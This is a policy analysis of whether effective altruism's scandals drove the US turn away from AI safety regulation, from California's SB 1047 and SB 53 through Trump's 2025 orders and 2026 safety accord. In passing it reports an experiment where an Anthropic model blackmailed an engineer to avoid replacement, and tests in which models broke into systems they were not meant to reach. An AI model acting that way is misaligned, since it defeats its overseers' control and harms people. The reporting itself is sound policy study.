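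Representative Lofgren had signed the December 2023 House letter criticising AI safety research, so she very likely knew about the EA network in Washington. Her first objection to SB 1047 was also about thin evidence. The article in From the New World followed her four objections with an attack on "Doomer billionaires", which it presented as what she had implied "far more carefully". But her own words are about evidence, liability and federal powers. Transformer favours a third explanation for her opposition, that Google was one of her major donors.

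### A second bill from the same author

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should regulate frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, reporting of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based SB 53 on the report, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

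The table compares the enrolled text of SB 1047 with SB 53 as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in its September analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
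| Release of a risky model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
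| Sponsors | CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action |
| Senate votes | 32–1, then 30–9 | 37–0 on an earlier version |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

Two of the three sponsors were the same for both bills. The third, the Secure AI Project, had the closest personal connection to FTX of any sponsor of either bill. *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*, from Steyer's campaign, names Nick Beckstead as the group's chief executive and co-founder. He ran the FTX Future Fund until he and his team resigned during FTX's collapse, according to the EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead*. His personal page, *About Me*, also lists jobs at Open Philanthropy and CAIS.

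Hendrycks was also still cited as an authority in Sacramento a year after the Gray Swan affair. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), quoted him at length on how persuasive AI could damage democracy.

The bill's content kept changing until the last weeks. Between July and September, Wiener dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee says he did this "to address opposition concerns". All the concessions it lists are about what companies would have to do, and the bill's sponsorship does not seem to have been a bargaining point. Anthropic supported the amended bill. Two business groups still opposed it, and three others said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further.

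### What else had changed by 2025

This makes the bills' content seem much more important than reputation. But the comparison includes only two bills, and they differed in more than their obligations.

CAIS, the sponsor that opponents had attacked most, was no longer a sponsor. Beckstead's history was public, but Newsom may not have known it, in which case it couldn't have influenced his decision. The test would be much stronger with evidence that opponents had raised the FTX link with Newsom before he signed.

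Newsom had said in 2024 that he wanted rules based on evidence, and the expert report gave him some evidence. A more cynical reading is that the report let him sign a bill without embarrassment by associating frontier AI regulation with Stanford and Berkeley instead of an EA-funded nonprofit. We would expect him to sign in 2025 under either reading, so his signature doesn't show which is right.

The evidence of danger had also grown. The committee's July analysis cited OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and an experiment in which an Anthropic model blackmailed an engineer to avoid replacement. Washington's position had changed too. In 2024 Newsom could point to a federal institute that was already working on the problem, but when he signed SB 53 in 2025, he presented the law as filling a gap that the federal government had left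 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

The comparison lacks a strict bill whose sponsors had no EA ties, but Newsom did veto something similar. The Teamsters, a union and not an effective altruist group, wanted to require a human operator in heavy autonomous vehicles. He rejected its bill in 2023 and a second version in September 2024, announcing the later veto the day before he rejected SB 1047. He again explained that California had to balance protection with innovation. He was not simply doing what the industry wanted, since he signed some laws that technology companies disliked, including one on addictive social media feeds for children. But he was evidently willing to veto a technology bill that had no EA sponsor.

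### New York's RAISE Act

New York provides a second check. By July 2025 both houses of its legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which required large developers to write safety protocols and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats, many times what California eventually adopted. The legislature passed the bill several months after President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and well after both EA scandals.

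Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to reduce the fines to $1 million and $3 million and bring the text closer to SB 53. In both states, the governor insisted on changing the obligations and signed weaker rules than the legislature had first approved.

New York is only a partly independent case, because Hochul could copy California's law and take reassurance from Newsom having signed it. Democrats also controlled both states, so the two laws show that EA's reputation did not stop Democrats from passing AI safety legislation, but not how Republicans would have reacted.

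### The vote that the necessity claim has to explain

California's legislature passed SB 1047 more than twenty-one months after FTX went bankrupt and nine months after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. An EA-funded group had sponsored the bill and helped write it, and opponents had spent the summer telling legislators about this connection. Still, 78 legislators in OpenAI's home state voted for the bill, whose rules were stricter than any in Biden's executive order.

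Voters don't seem to have been put off either. Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

A defender of the necessity claim can answer that legislators risked little by voting for SB 1047. They knew that Newsom might veto it, so they could please supporters of AI safety without having to deal with the law's effects. This is probably partly true, but it doesn't explain why Newsom then signed SB 53.

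A better answer is that the California vote is the wrong test, because Republicans carried out the federal reversal. A reputation can survive among Democrats in Sacramento while collapsing among Republicans in Washington. This answer saves the necessity claim but narrows it to national Republicans. The defender then has to show that the scandals changed their minds, and SB 1047 offers no evidence of that.

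The scandals could also have influenced Newsom through donors such as Conway, who owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. If Conway told Newsom that the same sort of people who had dismissed Altman were behind SB 1047, the OpenAI crisis may have helped to cause the veto. No such message has come to light, and Conway's investments already gave him a financial reason to fight a liability bill. The message would be evidence only that the crisis contributed to one veto, and Newsom signed a weaker law on the same subject a year later.

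## The 2025 federal reversal

If the scandals turned national Republicans against AI safety, the record of 2025 should show it. Trump and his officials explained their AI decisions in orders, speeches and press releases, and some also talked freely on podcasts and social media. They gave many reasons, and the timing of those reasons matters as much as their content.

### A promise in Iowa

At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, Trump promised that on his first day back in office he would cancel Biden's executive order on AI and ban the use of AI to "censor the speech of American citizens". He made this promise seven months before he chose a running mate and a year before he chose an AI adviser. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he also claimed that the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had used AI to censor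 political speech.

Trump made the promise less than five weeks after Biden signed the order, and a challenger hardly needs another reason to attack a president's newest policy. The promise also came eleven days after Sam Altman returned to OpenAI, soon enough to look like a reaction to the board crisis. But if the crisis had prompted him, one would expect a complaint about doomsayers or reckless directors, and his reported complaint was about the Department of Homeland Security.

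In July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform. The two-sentence AI plank calls Biden's order "dangerous", says it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas", and instead supports AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The plank does not mention effective altruism, FTX or OpenAI.

Both versions included free speech, but the concern about innovation does not appear in reports of the Iowa speech. If EA's troubles influenced the Republican position before the election, they may have done so in the months between the two versions, when technology investors were moving towards Trump. Fortune (2024) reported that JD Vance, who joined the ticket a week after the platform came out, had views shaped by his ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit AI regulation. Such people had probably followed the OpenAI crisis closely,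 but they also had money at stake and would have wanted looser rules even if the crisis had never happened.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute gave a simpler explanation in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. He called the plank an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone, by executive order. Using an executive order also made the policy fragile, because the next president could undo it by signing another.

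### Two orders in January

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, and the AI order was 59th on the list. Trump justified the revocations as a group by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", none of which has much to do with AI.

The list was selective, though. It includes an order that Biden signed on 16 January 2025 about jobs for former AmeriCorps volunteers, but not the order from two days earlier that opened federal land to data centres. Whoever compiled it apparently reviewed Biden's last weeks with some care, revoking the AI order about safety and keeping the one about building. That fits a preference for growth but doesn't show where the preference came from.

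The White House gave its reasons specific to AI three days later, in *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Trump wanted to remove "barriers to American AI innovation", keep AI free from ideological bias and secure American dominance. He told his science adviser, his national security adviser and David Sacks, his adviser on AI and crypto, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days.

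Trump's letter to the Speaker of the House, published in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirms that the first order made the revocation. The second order is often credited with it, and the press release issued with that order made the mistake more likely. Sacks's formal role in AI policy therefore begins with the replacement. He may have given advice during the transition, but by then the promise to revoke was a year old.

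The White House press release, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), presented the decision as a campaign promise kept. It accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control" and noted that Trump had signed an order on American AI leadership in 2019, nearly four years before FTX failed. His interest in leading on AI therefore did not depend on the scandals. But this doesn't show that he would always have rejected safety rules, since in 2019 hardly anyone was asking the federal government for rules on advanced models.

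Some of his supporters did connect the revocation with the AI safety movement. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels worked so hard to put in place". However, Gourley was an outside observer, and neither order contains anything similar.

### What Vance objected to in Paris

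On 11 February Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he sets out four aims: American AI should remain the world's standard, regulation should not kill a young industry, AI should be free of ideological bias and censorship, and workers should benefit from it. He briefly criticised Europe's rules for online content and data protection, but did not mention effective altruism, Bankman-Fried or OpenAI's board.

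He came closest to the subject when he asked who was "most aggressively demanding" regulation. He answered that it was companies that already led the market, and he advised governments to ask whether a safety rule served the public or the incumbent. He was objecting to successful businesses using safety to protect themselves. The OpenAI crisis would not have illustrated this well, because the directors worried about safety had lost to the company's commercial side.

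Vance also accused governments, businesses and nonprofits of pushing "social agendas" through AI. His example was image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. He probably did not mean EA-funded nonprofits, since they mostly worry about other things. He also said that not all safety concerns would "go out the window" (Hodges 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

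The next day the newsletter From the New World drew a link that Vance had not, claiming that Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz had funded almost the entire AI safety movement and that this movement had heavily influenced Biden's policy. It described an "SBF strategy" of asking Congress for strict rules that would hurt competitors more than oneself. By its account, the strategy ended in crypto with Bankman-Fried's conviction but continued in AI, where Moskovitz took over the funding. It also pointed out that Bankman-Fried had been the lead investor in one of Anthropic's funding rounds.

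By February 2025, anyone in the administration could have read an argument linking FTX to AI regulation. Its author admitted that people were often sceptical when he explained it, though he thought the mood was changing. In May, Sacks complained that many Republicans did not know where the ideology came from. Both men were trying to spread the FTX story, and both thought that much of their audience had yet to hear it or believe it.

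### The AI Safety Institute loses a word and keeps its tests

The US AI Safety Institute was an obvious target for attacks based on EA's reputation. Its leadership had included Paul Christiano, whose EA ties had caused a dispute in 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have cited that dispute when he announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

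Lutnick gave a different reason in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In Iowa, Trump had made the same complaint about censorship.

Lutnick told the centre to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and to test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". EA-funded researchers had warned about these dangers for years. He also gave the centre work on Chinese and other foreign systems, and told it to resist foreign regulation of American companies. He dropped the word "safety" and the suggestion that tests might lead to rules. But if he had meant to purge the government of effective altruists' concerns, he probably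 would not have kept the tests for biological and chemical weapons.

### Republicans who wanted state AI laws

The administration's clearest defeat came in the Senate, which voted 99-1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, had raised the idea at a hearing in May, where Altman told him it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of regulation, PBS reported. The House passed a ten-year ban as part of the bill. Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported the ban, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

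The ban would have threatened the kind of law that EA-linked groups were promoting in California and New York. Sacks had given his podcast account of the EA network only a month before the vote. If national Republicans were going to abandon AI regulation because of the movement's reputation, this vote was a likely time to do so.

A handful of Republican senators joined the Democrats in opposing the ban, which was enough to defeat it in a closely divided chamber. According to The Markup (2025), they objected that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and override the states. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, formerly Trump's press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who worried about child safety and privacy, agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws. The deal then collapsed,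 and Blackburn co-sponsored the amendment that removed the ban.

The final vote of 99–1 overstates the opposition to the ban. Inside Privacy reports that only Thom Tillis voted to keep it, so Cruz voted against his own measure once it was lost. The Republicans who really opposed the ban wanted to protect children, workers and state governments, not research into human extinction, so the vote can't show that they thought well of AI safety in the EA sense. But they still supported AI regulation in general, and they let all of it continue despite Sacks's warnings about who was behind part of it.

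### The action plan and the second attempt on state laws

Three weeks later the White House published the AI Action Plan. Sacks wrote it with Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had been an investor at Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) counted more than 90 recommendations, including loosening federal and state regulation and building more data centres with the energy to run them. At the launch Vance warned that if Americans "regulate ourselves to death", they should blame their own leaders.

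Trump had set the plan's purpose in January, when he ordered his advisers to find ways of achieving AI dominance. Sacks's view of effective altruism affected how he carried out that order. Defending the contribution claim would require identifying a recommendation that Sacks and Krishnan would not otherwise have made. The general preference for fewer rules doesn't count, because it was in their brief.

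In December 2025 Trump tried to get some of what the Senate had refused through an executive order. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) quotes the order's stated reason, that American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". By then attacks on effective altruism were a regular part of the argument over state laws, so this order should be considered separately from the revocation.

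### Who attacked effective altruism, and when

Cruz was attacking EA-funded influence well before Trump took office. In July 2024, as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, he opened an investigation into outside groups that paid the salaries of federal AI staff. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* calls Moskovitz "a leader of the 'Effective Altruism' movement" who was paying for fellows at the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Commerce.

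That November, after the election, Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign organisations trying to influence American AI policy should have registered as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) singles out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz warned of standards that would "empower unelected bureaucrats" to oversee AI development.

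These attacks show that Republican officials knew about EA before the reversal. But the attacks were about money and access, as was Politico's reporting in October 2023. Cruz grouped Moskovitz with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose associates had taken White House posts through the same staffing scheme. Schmidt had no part in the FTX fraud or the OpenAI crisis, so a wealthy outsider could attract Cruz's attention without a scandal.

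Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had made the connection to FTX even earlier. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the AI risk movement a cult and included Bankman-Fried among the donors it had attracted. Andreessen endorsed Trump in July 2024, and Krishnan went from his firm to the White House. The essay is therefore the best evidence that somebody close to the later decisions had linked the fraud to AI safety beforehand. But when Andreessen later explained his support for Trump, he emphasised a meeting with Biden's officials. He said they had told him that the government would let only a few AI companies exist.

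| Date | Promise or decision | Remark linking EA or its donors to AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | | Andreessen names Bankman-Fried as a donor to an AI risk "cult" |
| 2 Dec 2023 | Trump promises to cancel Biden's order | |
| July 2024 | The Republican platform repeats the promise | Cruz objects to EA money behind federal AI staff |
| 20–23 Jan 2025 | Trump revokes and replaces the order | |
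| 11–12 Feb 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris | From the New World blames Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz for Biden's policy |
| 31 May 2025 | | Sacks describes an EA network on his podcast |
| 3 June 2025 | Lutnick renames the AI Safety Institute | |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate removes the ban on state laws | |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the action plan | |
| Nov 2025 | | Sacks attacks a "Doomer Industrial Complex" |
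| Dec 2025 | Trump signs the order against state laws | |

Sacks made his most quoted attack in November 2025, when he wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by EA billionaires including Bankman-Fried, had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. As evidence he cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg 2025) also quotes the EA writer Matthew Adelstein's reply that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. This is a good objection, because a campaign about extinction should have made people worry about that.

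The post came ten months after the revocation and nearly four months after the action plan, so it cannot have caused either. It came a few weeks before the December order, when Republicans were again arguing over a ban on state AI laws. Sacks had wanted the ban since at least the summer, and public distrust of AI was an obstacle. The attack looks like an attempt to win the existing debate over the ban.

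The industry used the same line that month. Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million to spend on behalf of AI companies, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. The committee's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, also spoke for the crypto industry's committee and had once advised Chuck Schumer. He told Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that Bores was doing the work of the effective altruism movement. Bores replied that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman", and thought the attack had helped his campaign.

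### How the record does on the two tests

The necessity claim passes the hoop test for the revocation only if Trump or the people around him already connected the scandals with AI safety in December 2023, when he committed to the revocation. Andreessen had published the connection by then, but he was not yet a Trump supporter, and none of Trump's known statements suggest that he had heard of it. On the public record, the claim therefore fails the test. Evidence of a private conversation could change that result, but anyone relying on it would also have to explain why Trump talked about censorship instead.

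The claim that the scandals were necessary for the reversal could also hold if they helped Trump win. If they didn't, he would still have won and revoked the order, as he had already promised. The later decisions followed from the policy he set in his first week.

The contribution claim does better. Sacks had described the EA network, including Bankman-Fried, nearly two months before he and Krishnan finished the action plan, and Cruz had complained about EA money almost a year before he pushed for the ban on state laws. For these two measures, the claim passes at least the part of the hoop test that concerns EA, though Cruz's known complaints were not about the fraud. This support is weak because both men also disliked AI regulation for other reasons, and Cruz's push for the ban failed.

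There is no conclusive evidence for either claim. The strongest evidence is the May podcast, in which Sacks, an official with power over AI policy, explained before the plan appeared what he thought was wrong with the other side. But he objected to the network's aims and influence, and did not argue that a fraud or a failed boardroom fight had shown its warnings to be false. The internal papers of the transition and the White House, which might contain better evidence, are not public.

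The rhetoric claim passes its hoop test, which requires that officials used the scandals to defend the turn. Sacks did so repeatedly, but on a podcast and on social media. The administration's official language drew very little on the scandals. The January orders, Vance's speech and Lutnick's statement rely instead on innovation, dominance, bias and censorship.

Even Sacks could make his argument without blaming effective altruism. At Davos in January 2026 he cited the same Chinese and American figures and again warned that pessimism could cause the United States to lose the AI race. In the remarks Bove reported, he blamed the prospect of 1,200 different state laws and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for a moratorium on building data centres.

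## The 2026 federal safety measures and the campaign against effective altruism

In June 2026, less than five months after David Sacks spoke at Davos, President Trump signed an order inviting companies to show their most capable models to the government before release. In September his officials attacked effective altruism by name, and about two weeks later he signed a safety accord with six AI companies. That sequence would be unlikely if the movement's reputation decided federal AI policy.

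### Mythos and the testing agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic feared hackers could use the model for devastating attacks on critical infrastructure. The company shared Mythos with the US government and a small group of technology companies and financial institutions.

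The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, Platformer reported in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those companies and the government. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Kahn describes the White House's opposition as ad hoc licensing of a single model, because officials paid less attention to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had tested almost as well.

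In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, early access to their models for review. Biden's order had told companies to test new models and share the results before release, so Trump was reviving part of a policy he had revoked on his first day. Platformer attributed the change to Mythos. Its columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but other reporters gave the same explanation.

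### Ninety days, then thirty

White House officials disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The draft order was milder, letting companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing by security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order, and executives were already travelling to Washington for the signing on 21 May when Trump called it off.

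Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning. According to Politico's account, which Kahn summarises, he told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called Trump. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that they won over officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

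A remark from that week comes closer than anything else in 2026 to linking a policy decision with the safety movement's bad reputation. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who called the order "just something doomers wanted". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the words to Sacks, but the speaker was probably someone else, because the source also told Axios that Sacks "hated" the order. The same source said the order was delayed mainly because Trump hates regulation. "Doomer" is also a broader insult than "effective altruist", because it covers anyone who expects AI to end badly.

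Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the NSA's director decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. Like the May draft, the order rules out compulsory licensing. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some in the industry had wanted only 14 days.

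The order does not contain the word "safety". Trump justified it by citing "new national security considerations", and the White House press release, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Trump could therefore bring back early access without conceding any point to people who worried about extinction.

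Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worried that such an open-ended order would give officials new ways to control AI. It is still hard to say which of them was closer to the truth. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was ready but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

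### The September campaign

The campaign began after a week of prominent warnings about AI risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, issued safety warnings that spread quickly through Washington. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for slower development after AI agents hacked into outside companies. Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

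On 14 September Trump joined in, writing "I am the Hoax Buster" and describing the hoax as the idea "that AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World" (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026)). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that he blamed a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he telephoned a summit organised by Sacks's podcast and told the audience that robots would not take over.

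Trump did not mention effective altruism in the remarks that reporters quoted, but his officials did. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (Nolan and Forlini).

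Hegseth was probably thinking of a contract dispute with Anthropic, the AI company most often linked to effective altruism. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use", and the administration had responded by trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". That dispute explains Hegseth's choice of target at least as well as FTX does.

The following week a memo about the movement circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, obtained a copy and report that its author was a Trump political adviser who did not work there. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who had built the network. According to the memo, the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp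 over families, future hypothetical people over the living". (The shrimp are there because some effective altruists study whether they can suffer.)

The memo also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, which makes it the best evidence from 2026 for the rhetoric claim. But Curi and Caputo say that the adviser did not connect him to the other complaints, which included abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. The adviser was writing with Trump in mind and could have built the whole case around a famous fraud, but most of the reported material is about foreign values, presumably because the adviser thought those would bother Trump more.

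### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after the "Hoax Buster" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (He had adopted "super intelligence" as the official name for all AI.) Amodei signed too, as did Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

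- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as models that break into other systems.
- An internal team to check that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again.
- An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

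These commitments go well beyond the June order, which was about hacking. "Alignment" is safety researchers' own term for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and EA-linked donors have funded work on it for years. SB 1047 would have required outside audits in California, and Scott Wiener dropped them from SB 53 to meet objections. A year later, Trump got the largest developers to promise outside audits, in the same month that his officials called effective altruism dangerous.

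Trump did not make the promise enforceable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord's text allows that laws or regulations may make sense later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump.

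On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting, points out that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls before anyone has settled what they should monitor.

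### What moved the administration

*The White House’s policy pivot*, in The Week, summarises The Verge's account of the spring, which gives three causes for the pivot: Mythos frightened the security agencies, other countries began writing their own AI rules, and Sacks lost his White House post.

The Mythos explanation is the best supported. Reporters who disagree about much else agree on it, the June order is about hacking, and officials gave national security as their reason. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models got into systems they were not supposed to reach, which gave the administration another reason to worry. The accord specifically covers that behaviour, and Basu presents it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

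Sacks left in late March, before the policy changed, but his departure explains less than that timing suggests. His absence may have let the plan get as far as a signing ceremony, but he could still stop the ceremony with a telephone call. The summary also doesn't explain how foreign rules would have influenced Trump, who had spent a year complaining about them.

On 22 May, the day after Trump cancelled the signing, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, released a poll of Republican voters. Kahn reported that 79% favoured government safety testing of AI models before release, and 87% favoured letting the government block models that pose a national security threat. The poll may overstate support, because the institute campaigns for such rules and few people will tell a pollster that they oppose safety testing. Even after a generous allowance for that, the results suggest that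 Trump's own voters would not have punished him for signing.

Some of Trump's allies were asking him to go further. That week more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. The conservative group Humans First organised the letter. Bannon's politics are very far from effective altruism, so by May at least one argument for oversight had reached Trump from people whose influence did not depend on the movement's reputation.

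By September the public seemed worried about the danger that Trump was calling a hoax. On the 23rd, Nolan and Forlini cited a recent Politico poll in which 63% of Americans believed that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. They added that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the campaign began. A single poll can't establish growth, and "at least a moderate risk" covers both mild and severe worry, but the result does suggest that most people were still afraid despite the campaign.

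### Attacks and oversight in the same month

In the second half of September 2026, the president was calling the danger of AI a hoax, the Pentagon was attacking effective altruism by name, and a memo against the movement was circulating in the White House. Trump still signed the accord, and the memo's main target signed alongside him. If the movement's standing determined American AI policy, federal oversight should have been least likely then, so the signing is evidence against the claim that a discredited movement keeps safety off the agenda.

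The safety measures and the campaign against effective altruism overlapped for only part of the year, though. Officials made the testing agreements, signed the June order and finished the August framework before the campaign began. Sacks had been attacking the movement since 2025, but he no longer held his White House post, and the rest of the government had not joined him. Only the accord and the December deadlines came after officials had begun attacking the movement regularly.

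The attacks are also an unreliable measure of the movement's standing, because politicians seldom denounce a movement that nobody listens to. The campaign started within days of the AI leaders' calls for a slowdown, and Trump's allies may have attacked effective altruism because they thought its ideas were winning. The hacking incidents and the warnings could then have produced both the attacks and the accord. If so, the movement's influence was at a high point in September, and an accord that month would not be surprising.

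A defender of the scandal explanation can argue this, but must then accept that a cause supposedly ruined by the scandals had become influential enough by 2026 to alarm the White House. Either the damage was never very severe, or Mythos and the hacking incidents reversed it within months. In both cases, reputation appears to have had less influence than evidence of danger.

### Weakened, perhaps, by the attacks

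The best reply is that the attacks could have weakened the measures without preventing them. The accord is voluntary and the companies police themselves. Without the hostility to "doomers", Trump might have signed something with penalties. This is a reasonably specific version of the contribution claim.

The best evidence that the campaign against effective altruism weakened the order is the review period, which shrank from 90 days to 30 after Sacks and the technology executives intervened. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the change as "the AI industry's latest victory". At least one person familiar with the discussions thought it relevant that doomers had wanted the order. So hostility to the safety movement may have shortened the government's access by sixty days.

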